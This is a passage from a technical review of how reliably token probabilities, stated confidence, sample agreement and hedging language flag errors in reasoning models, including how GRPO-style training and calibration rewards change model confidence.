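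A teacher's disagreement doesn't prove that the student is wrong. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) used one model, Qwen3-4B, in both roles and gave it the correct answer when it acted as the teacher. Local uncertainty and disagreement were weak predictors of whether the teacher's preferred token would help the student. The test selected positions where the teacher was uncertain, so it is weaker evidence about cases where teacher and student are both confident but disagree. The 3% to 15% figure is therefore a rate of disagreement, and the rate of confident errors could be much lower. It could also be higher in some places, because a teacher that shares the student's misconception won't disagree with the student.

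### Familiar phrases and wrong tokens

A model may assign high probability to a wrong token because that token often appears in similar places in the training text. Li and colleagues tested this explanation with OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose training text researchers can search. At each position, they took the 20 most likely tokens and counted how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training text. They computed the rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities. A correlation near 1 means the model ranks the tokens in nearly the same order as the counts, as would be expected if the rest of the problem had little influence.

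In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list. It went through the list and then wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The correlation for the "5" was 0.81, and "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the training text. The corresponding scores for associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer were only 0.03 and 0.24.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens in the first faulty step of each chain and checked which of the three scores was highest. The score for the immediately preceding words was highest in 44% to 67% of cases, depending on the task. They describe this kind of memorization as the leading cause of errors, but the percentages don't establish a cause. One of the three scores must be highest for every token, and the breakdown for correct tokens could look similar.

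Within the faulty steps, picking the token with the highest of its three scores found a wrong token 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. On grade-school mathematics problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. Wrong tokens therefore tend to follow familiar patterns more closely than the tokens around them.

The effect of memorization depended on how familiar the problem was. In the original problems, correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones. Li and colleagues also made unusual versions, for example by replacing whole numbers with decimals or binary numbers. In these versions, incorrect steps had the higher scores, and the model's accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. This reversal would make sense if the model follows familiar phrases in both cases and the phrases fit only the ordinary problems.

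A rank correlation doesn't measure confidence, though. The model's ranking can match phrase frequency perfectly whether its first choice has a probability of 0.99 or 0.30. Li and colleagues had the token probabilities for these chains, so sorting the wrong tokens by surprisal would show directly how many the model had assigned high probability.

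## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change confidence

Some confident errors come from familiar patterns in the training text. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and tends to raise the models' confidence. If confidence rises in both right and wrong chains of reasoning, token probabilities may be worse at exposing errors than they were before this training.

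The later stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several chains for a question with a known answer, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in right chains more likely and the tokens in wrong chains less likely. GRPO, the most common method, compares each chain with the others for the same question. If chain $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

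$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of eight chains are right, each right chain has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The reward ignores how confident the model was and how it reached the answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation.

### Why probability concentrates on a few chains

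Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trace overconfidence to this objective. For a single question, RLVR maximizes the total probability of the correct chains,

$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} p(y),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of chains with the right answer. Their "mode collapse" proposition holds that, without an explicit reward for entropy, any solution that maximizes $J$ gives all the probability to one correct chain. The proof treats the problem as a linear program. Such a program always has an optimum at a corner of the set of possible solutions, and each corner here is a single chain with a probability of 1.

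The proof does not fully support the proposition. If two correct chains have a probability of 0.5 each, $J$ is also 1, and according to the detailed version of the proof, any distribution over correct chains is equally good. The proof therefore shows that the objective does nothing to preserve variety, but not that the objective must eliminate it. The proof also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over chains, that training reaches the optimum, and that no other term in the objective constrains the model.

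How training proceeds gives a better reason to expect concentration. Suppose a model has only three possible chains for a question. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is wrong and has 0.2. If training adjusts a separate score for each chain, the average push on a chain's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.8 here. Although A and B are both correct, the push is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B because the model samples A more often, so A's lead over B grows with each update.

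On its training questions, a model at the optimum concentrates on correct chains, so it is certain and always right, which isn't overconfidence. Overconfidence can arise on new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on a training question carries over to similar questions, where the same approach may be wrong. This resembles the continuity argument that Veličković and colleagues used for copying, but it doesn't establish how similar two questions must be for the certainty to carry over.

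### Token probabilities before and after training

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared the average log-probability per token, which is minus the logarithm of perplexity, in right and wrong responses. Before training, this average was generally higher for right responses. After training, it was higher for both groups and the gap between them was narrower.

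Jin and colleagues then added a term to the objective equal to a coefficient times the average token entropy. A coefficient of −0.001 penalizes entropy, and coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reward it. Overconfidence was worst at −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The fall in entropy followed a similar order. This suggests that pushing entropy down makes overconfidence worse, and it is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the entropy term directly, though it comes from one model.

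Accuracy doesn't seem to require the collapse in entropy. In another run, the researchers strengthened the entropy reward whenever entropy fell below its level before training and weakened it otherwise. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than in the ordinary run.

Tokens with a positive advantage contribute most to the collapse, according to their analysis, and GRPO adds to it by removing the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one round of updates. A token at 0.80 can therefore rise to 0.96, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so a rare token that leads to a right answer gains little. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but confidence still rose when Ma and colleagues used the same limit with a different model.

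A narrower gap between the average confidence of right and wrong responses doesn't necessarily make them harder to tell apart, because the spread within each group may shrink too. If confidence is normally distributed in both groups, a gap of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and so does a gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 during training, so the standard deviation fell by roughly 60%. If the gap had also narrowed by 60%, confidence would still have ranked right responses above wrong ones as well as before.

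Ma and colleagues, who also measured ranking, trained Qwen3-8B with its long thinking mode switched off and computed confidence from token probabilities. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all tokens, which would give a value near 0 for a response of hundreds of tokens, so the figures are presumably averages per token. If so, perplexity fell from about 1.14 to 1.02.

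The table shows results before and after GRPO training. The overconfidence column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Problem set | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.078 → 0.104 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
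| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.483 → 0.556 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.255 → 0.277 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.315 → 0.370 | 0.759 → 0.693 |

ECE improved and overconfidence worsened on every set. Both can happen because a model that is nearly always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often, even if it becomes more certain about its mistakes. AUROC fell on four of the five sets, but two of the drops are smaller than 0.02, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. AUROC rose after training on three sets of programming problems. The evidence that training raises confidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

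### The division by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO's division by $\sigma$ can cause overconfidence by itself. Their models reasoned about an event with a random outcome and then stated a probability for it. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, but models trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. Removing the division by $\sigma$ from GRPO fixed the overconfidence.

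For example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. When the event happens, the reward for 0.9 is 0.25 higher than for 0.7. When it doesn't, the reward for 0.9 is 1.10 lower. The accurate prediction, 0.7, therefore has an average reward 0.15 higher. But dividing by the standard deviation turns every pair of rewards into +1 and −1, whatever the difference between them. The prediction of 0.9 then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, so training favors it.

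This result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics problems. When the only reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, the division changes how strongly a question affects the model but not which of its chains become more likely. The reward also doesn't depend on a stated probability, so removing the division wouldn't train the model to be calibrated. The concentration that Jin and colleagues measured can arise without the cause of overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec identified in forecasts.

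Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, build a measure equivalent to perplexity into the training itself. Their method, EGPO, weights each response's update by the group's average surprisal divided by the response's own. The weight is kept at or above 1 for right responses and at or below 1 for wrong ones. A confident right answer gets a larger update than a hesitant one, while a confident wrong answer gets the ordinary penalty and a hesitant wrong answer a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues report higher accuracy. The effect on perplexity as an error signal is harder to predict, because the method reinforces confidence in right answers but adds no penalty for confident errors.

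### More reasoning at the time of use

A user can also make a model reason for longer without retraining it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects confidence in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, two models from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models were asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 because the companies don't release token probabilities.

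The effect on calibration depended on whether longer reasoning helped. On GPQA's science questions, increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. When a model never learned a fact, longer reasoning can produce more arguments for a guess but can't retrieve the answer.

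Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the models became that much surer of their wrong answers. The study doesn't report the change for questions that the models always got right. If confidence rose by as much there, ranking would be unaffected.

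Each model received its own first reasoning chain in a fresh session, with instructions to find flaws in it and state a confidence in the answer. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

### Cutting chains short

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut each reasoning chain at 10% intervals of its token count, added a marker that ends the reasoning, and read the probabilities of the answer letters at the next position. These probabilities measure confidence in the answer letter, not in the tokens of the chain. They tested five open models, three Qwen3 and two GPT-OSS, on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

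Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from between 31% and 42%, depending on the model, with no reasoning to between 49% and 73% with the full reasoning chain. Confidence also rose as the models reasoned, for both right and wrong answers. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA-Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro, so more reasoning didn't make wrong answers easier to spot.

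Part of the rise in confidence is almost automatic, because once a chain has argued for option C and stated it as the answer, any competent language model will predict "C" next, whether or not the argument is sound. The letter's probability then mostly measures how clearly the chain states a conclusion. Formatting can also affect this probability. Qwen3-8B often put a formatting command for the final answer in its chains, which biased the next token toward "A", and its accuracy fell when the last tenth of the chain was included.

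The set of wrong answers also changes from one cut to the next. Early on, it includes questions that the model will soon solve. By the end, it consists of questions the model kept getting wrong and the 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions that it answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after it. A stable gap in confidence therefore doesn't mean that confidence stayed equally informative about the same questions.

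The content of the chain affects accuracy more than its length does. Full chains improved accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Random tokens of the same length changed it by −4 to +4 points, and the model's own tokens in shuffled order improved it by at most 11. Ballon and colleagues also took chains that had led to wrong answers and had another, usually stronger, model continue from part of each one. On GPQA-Diamond, the second model reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when given the first fifth of the chain, but in only 26% to 50% when given the first four-fifths. A model has trouble abandoning a long wrong argument even when it didn't write it, although the chains that are still wrong after four-fifths may also belong to harder questions.

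### Rewarding calibration

The overconfidence that RLVR produces may be a fault of the reward. If the reward covers only correctness, a model has no reason to be calibrated, and researchers have tried to give it one. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

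$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the confidence $c$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. The reward therefore encourages the model both to report its confidence accurately and to answer correctly more often.

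Over all five test sets, RLCR was less than a point behind a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence, although Ma and colleagues report that RLCR reduces accuracy. RLCR was more accurate than that GRPO model on MATH500 and both AMC sets. On AIME 2024, it scored 32.8% compared with 40.0%, a difference of about two problems, while ECE fell from 0.515 to 0.224.

To explain the tradeoff, they prove that the direction of change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. In an overconfident model, the quickest way to lower average confidence is to make confident chains less likely, which also lowers accuracy if those chains are right more often than the rest. But they hold accuracy fixed when computing the effect on calibration error. Raising an overconfident model's accuracy also narrows the gap between its accuracy and its confidence, and if the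 error is the square of that gap, including this effect removes the conflict. The proposition therefore shows that lowering confidence carelessly can hurt accuracy, but it doesn't show that accurate models must be overconfident.

Their own method, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence is halfway between the response's own correctness and the share of right answers in its group. Accuracy over the five sets was 60.8%, about the same as for ordinary GRPO, and ECE was 0.128. When both rewards applied to the whole response, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258.

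Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compared several of these methods on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. All the models started from Qwen3-8B and were trained on mathematics. As before, confidence means the confidence stated in the models' output.

| Training | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | AUROC, math | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
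|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

In these tests, rewarding calibration did not reduce accuracy, and RLCR and DCPO both improved ranking. The benefits were smaller outside mathematics, where ECE stayed above 0.3 for both. Both methods train the confidence statement at the end of a response, and they could leave the perplexity of the chain as low as ordinary RLVR does. They therefore serve more as an alternative to token probabilities than as a way to fix them.

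### Confidence values still cluster

Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence remains concentrated on a few values even when the reward penalizes it. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they gave wrong answers the same high values as right ones. During RLCR training, ECE fell, but Qwen3-8B still used few different values per question. After training, the model was 39.1 points less accurate on the hard problem set MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

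The cause is the same rule that favored chain A over chain B. A model learns only from the confidence values it samples, and the push on each value is proportional to its probability. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question. It states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30, the ideal value, in the other 1%. The push toward 0.30 is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time.

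CalibSFT addresses this with a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses per question and replace the stated confidence in each with a target, the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If 10 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. The fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole range. It is trained on the confidence targets in all of these responses, but on the reasoning only in the right ones.

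The evidence on ranking is less consistent than the evidence on clustering. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC didn't improve during RLCR training, yet their finished RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.824 on the mathematics test sets, compared with 0.719 for the original model. Clustering limits how finely a model can rank its answers, but a model that uses only a few confidence values can still rank fairly well if it gives the lower ones mostly to wrong answers.

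### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling a model's confidence without changing the order of its answers can fix poor calibration but not poor ranking. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right. The model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.975 and an accuracy of 50%. But the ranking is perfect, so a formula fitted on labeled answers can map the first two values to nearly 1 and the other two to nearly 0. If the first and last answers are right instead, AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. An order-preserving formula can't change that, because the last answer will still rank below the two wrong ones.

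If RLVR only compresses token confidence into a narrow range near 1, a new perplexity threshold, or a new conversion from confidence to probability of correctness, can correct for this after training. The original model's threshold would fail because nearly every chain from the trained model would pass it. If RLVR also makes confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, the fix requires new information, such as a stated confidence that the model has learned to vary, or agreement among several samples.

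Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. With CalibSFT alone, ECE on questions outside mathematics fell from 0.469 to 0.255, meaning that confidence was closer to actual accuracy on average. But AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612, so confidence was less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Ma and colleagues also tested a more flexible correction on their GRPO model, training a small neural network to predict the model's success rate on each question from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. On AIME 2024, ECE fell only from 0.370 to 0.363, and average AUROC over the five sets was 0.575. They conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation too much for later correction. But the same model's unprocessed token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.749, so they still contained information about correctness that was lost in the added network's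 predictions.

Ma and colleagues calculated AUROCs across different problems, so these aren't directly comparable with Mallappa's results within single problems. The AUROCs also can't show whether RLVR made right and wrong chains for the same problem harder to tell apart.

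## Whether uncertainty about the answer works better than uncertainty about tokens

Token uncertainty rises wherever a model could continue in several ways, even if they all mean the same thing. For example, "So x = 4", "Therefore x equals 4" and "This gives x = 4" state the same conclusion, but the model divides its probability among their first words. How often the model reaches 4 across repeated samples may therefore be a better indicator of whether 4 is right than its token uncertainty.

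### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Three of them had proposed the measure a year earlier. The model answers the same question several times, and a second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With $p(c)$ for the probability of group $c$,

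$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c).$$

The probabilities can come from the tokens or from simply counting the answers in each group. Both versions performed about equally well.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital five times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". Treated as five separate strings, the answers have an entropy of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. Grouped by meaning, they form two groups, with four answers for Canberra and one for Sydney, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. The remaining 1.11 comes from the four ways of writing "Canberra" ($0.8 \times \ln 4$). If the fifth answer had also named Canberra in new words, the entropy over strings would still be 1.61, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

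Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models answered in full sentences, which can word the same answer in many ways. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as two meanings and so registered uncertainty about a correct answer.

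Grouping is much easier in mathematics, where two answers match if they are the same number. Semantic entropy then becomes answer entropy, which carries much the same information as the share of chains that give the majority answer.

### Agreement among long chains

These models wrote short answers. A reasoning model has to write a whole chain of reasoning for every sample, so the method takes a lot of computation, and the extra reasoning may change what agreement means. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty measures on five models, with and without reasoning. The two measures that performed best overall are related to semantic entropy and, like it, score agreement among sampled answers. But the ranking depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first.

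Results from *SELFDOUBT*, whose main method uses the wording of a reasoning chain, are less favorable to semantic entropy. Across seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.745 for the confidence that the models stated in a single response.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) examined this comparison in more detail, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. They measured agreement as the share of chains that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC.

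| Signal | Chains per question | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

On average, agreement did worse than stated confidence at every sample size, though it did better on AIME and on law. Combining the two signals with two chains worked better than using either signal alone with eight, so they must miss partly different errors.

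Agreement between two chains is a weak signal partly because two answers can only match or differ. If the chains matched on 90% of the questions the model got right and on 50% of those it got wrong, AUROC would be only 0.70, because half of the comparisons between a right and a wrong answer would be ties. But agreement was also much less informative with long reasoning than with short reasoning when Del and colleagues compared the two in GPT-OSS-20B using the same total number of tokens. They suggest that a long chain may already explore and reject alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between chains.

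Models without long reasoning seem to show the opposite order. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement had a higher AUROC than perplexity or stated confidence on every question set, for both models it tested. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.694 for perplexity and 0.636 for stated confidence. All these figures compare answers to different questions, so they partly measure how well each signal detects question difficulty.

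### Answer entropy after each step

Agreement among finished chains can't show where one chain went wrong. Zhao (2026) therefore measured answer entropy within each chain in the preprint *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one chain for each of 300 GSM8K problems. Zhao split each chain into steps, about five on average, and had the model complete the solution five times from the end of each step. Zhao then calculated the entropy at each point from the spread of the five answers.

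A chain whose entropies after successive steps are 0.95, 0.50 and 0 passes Zhao's test, which requires that entropy never rise by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. A chain with entropies of 0.50, 0, 0.67 and 0 fails, although it also ends in complete agreement. A chain that stays at 0 passes, since the test doesn't require entropy to fall.

Entropy never rose in 221 of the 300 chains, and 68.8% of those chains were right, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness (rank correlation −0.06). One reason may be that a model often starts an easy problem with little uncertainty, so its entropy can't drop much. Another may be that a chain can converge on a wrong answer. The average drop was slightly larger in wrong chains (0.68) than in right ones (0.59).

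The difference between the two groups also appeared in larger runs and with a second model.

| Model and problems | Chains in which entropy never rose | Accuracy of those chains | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 GSM8K problems | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500 MATH-500 problems | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
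| Mistral-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

In the first two rows, overall accuracy was 63.0% on the 300 problems but 89.5% on the full set, which is far too large a difference for a random sample of that size. Either the model wrote its answers differently or the program read them differently. Three repetitions with other random seeds also had higher accuracy than the first run, and their gaps were only 5.2 to 13.8 points. The 11.5-point gap on the full set is therefore a better estimate for GSM8K than the first run's 22 points.

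Many wrong chains also pass the test. Entropy never rose in 69 of the 111 wrong chains in the first run, or in about 61 of the 138 in the full GSM8K run. The test caught a larger share of the errors on the harder MATH-500 problems, where only about 49 of 303 wrong chains passed, but most right chains failed it too.

Five completions give a coarse measurement. If all five produce an answer, entropy can take only seven values, and the closest two are 0.105 apart. Zhao reports that the gap didn't change when the permitted rise varied between 0 and 0.10, but with five answers that result is nearly guaranteed. Measured entropy can also rise by chance when the model's uncertainty hasn't changed. If a model would reach the same answer 90% of the time at two successive steps, there is a 24% chance that all five completions agree at the first step and at least one differs at the second.

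Apparent rises like this are more likely when the model is less certain, and longer chains have more opportunities for them. Entropy never rose in 81.2% of the chains with at most three steps, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. DeepConf's lowest-window score has a similar problem, since it also falls as a chain gets longer. But the never-rising chains were still more often right after Zhao controlled for chain length, question length and agreement among three separately sampled chains.

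Zhao also compared the scores as a way to decide which questions to answer. A risk–coverage curve plots the model's error rate against the share of questions it answers, starting with those that have the best scores, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The area was 0.311 for entropy that never rises and 0.310 for chain length, so counting steps did equally well. When the model answered only 73.7% of the questions, accuracy was 68.8% with the entropy test and 65.6% with the shortest chains. Agreement among three complete chains did better still, at 70.6%, and needed about 830 tokens per question instead of roughly 1,500.

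Token probabilities weren't clearly worse than answer entropy at predicting correctness in this experiment. The average log-probability of the tokens in the first step, which takes no extra computation, had a rank correlation of 0.166 with correctness, compared with 0.093 for answer entropy at the final step and 0.200 for answer entropy never rising.

Zhao reports that the calibration error of token confidence grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. However, few of the chains had eight steps, and those that did probably came from harder problems. Average confidence barely changed between steps, so the error may have grown because the remaining chains were less accurate, not because token confidence becomes less reliable as a chain goes on.

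### The tokens of the answer alone

Looking only at the tokens that state the final answer would be much cheaper, since it avoids both the additional samples and the varied wording of the reasoning. But the probability of those tokens depends on the chain before them. The model's overall probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the chains $c$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, c).$$

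Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15, and after each chain the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of 12 is about 0.60, but the answer token in any one chain has a probability of 0.99, whether the answer is 12 or 15. Sampling several chains gives an estimate of the overall probability, which a single chain's answer token can't provide.

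*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compared uncertainty over the answer tokens with uncertainty over the whole response in nine open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and BBH, which mixes logic, mathematics and common-sense questions. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models.

| Measure | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
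|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, answer only | 0.609 | 0.742 | 0.650 |
| Average token probability, whole response | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| Average token entropy, whole response | 0.618 | 0.693 | 0.594 |
| Total token entropy, whole response | 0.671 | 0.786 | 0.636 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.664 | 0.795 | 0.795 |

Averaging token probabilities over the answer alone raised AUROC by more than 5 points on MATH and BBH but made no difference on GSM8K. Li and colleagues didn't compute entropy for the answer alone, so only the probabilities can be compared directly. On both mathematics sets, total entropy did better than any average, which they attribute to wrong responses being longer. The BBH figure for agreement is identical to the MATH figure, including its margin of error, and may be a copying mistake.

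The answer-only probabilities were also badly calibrated. The researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were right. The calibration error on GSM8K was 0.494, which means the average confidence must have been about 0.99. To correct this, they approximated the sum over chains. They followed the model's attention weights back from the answer to at most ten influential tokens and tried alternatives to them one at a time. On MATH, this reduced the calibration error from 0.481 to 0.258, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.742 to 0.695. A much better approximation might have to vary entire lines of reasoning, as independent samples do.

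Ballon and colleagues' experiments with truncated reasoning chains suggested that the probability of an answer letter partly measures how clearly the chain has already stated its conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar finding for models that process images as well as text. Confidence in the answer tokens was higher when the answer had appeared more often in the reasoning. Confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, so length alone can't explain why reasoning increased confidence on average.

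### Doubt expressed in the text

The wording of a chain is available even when a company withholds token probabilities. *SELFDOUBT* counts hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "not sure", and checking expressions such as "let me check". For a chain with $h$ of the first and $v$ of the second, the score is

$$\mathrm{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}.$$

A chain with four hedges scores 2 if it has one check and 1 if it has three. A program compiles a separate list of expressions for each model from 90 chains, without using the correct answers.

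Of the 1,384 chains with no hedging, which made up 25.4% of all chains, 1,330 (96.1%) were right. *SELFDOUBT* reports a manual review of the 54 errors that classified only eight as real mistakes by the model and attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. The paper doesn't describe a similar review of the answers marked right, so its corrected figure of 99.4% may be too high.

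The usefulness of this rule depends on the model. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses had no hedging, and 98.1% of those were right. Fewer than 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses had no hedging, and four of those seven were right. Anthropic and Google release only summaries of the reasoning, so the hedging may reflect how the summary is written as well as the model's uncertainty.

Over all chains, the ratio alone had an average AUROC of 0.751, slightly above semantic entropy. Combining it with stated confidence raised this to 0.790. Combining stated confidence with chain length instead gave 0.775, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Since longer chains have more room for hedging, the rule may also select short chains on easy questions.

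*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning chains that express doubt are less accurate, including when compared with other chains on the same question. The study used GPT-4o to label nine traits in 15,282 chains from 15 models. Models trained for long reasoning acknowledged uncertainty three to seven times as often as comparable models without that training. In text-only models, chains that acknowledged uncertainty were right 13.9 percentage points less often than the others. The study then sampled eight chains for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. In the reasoning version, chains that expressed doubt were about as accurate as other chains on the same problem (+0.6 points). In the other version, they were 9.4 points less accurate.

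The two studies can both be right, because *SELFDOUBT* compares different questions, while the second test compares attempts at the same question. They also measure different things. Long chains express doubt so often that its presence alone may mean little, even if the balance between doubt and checking is informative.

In Nyandwi and colleagues' text-only results, one of the positive traits most strongly linked to correct answers was "confidence calibration", where the certainty in the text matches the strength of the reasoning. Chains with this trait were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% without it. But GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labeled the chains, so it could easily have labeled a confident chain overconfident because its answer was wrong. The trait may therefore partly restate correctness.

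Words of doubt also influence what a model does next. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted one sentence of confidence or doubt into a fixed chain and recorded whether the model answered directly or passed the problem to a tool. Switching between confidence and doubt changed this choice by a median of 20.6 points in open models. The changes were only slightly better targeted than random ones, by a median of 2 points. Theron's experiment with altered confidence figures showed a similar response to doubt, whether or not the preceding step was wrong.

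### When a model repeats its mistake

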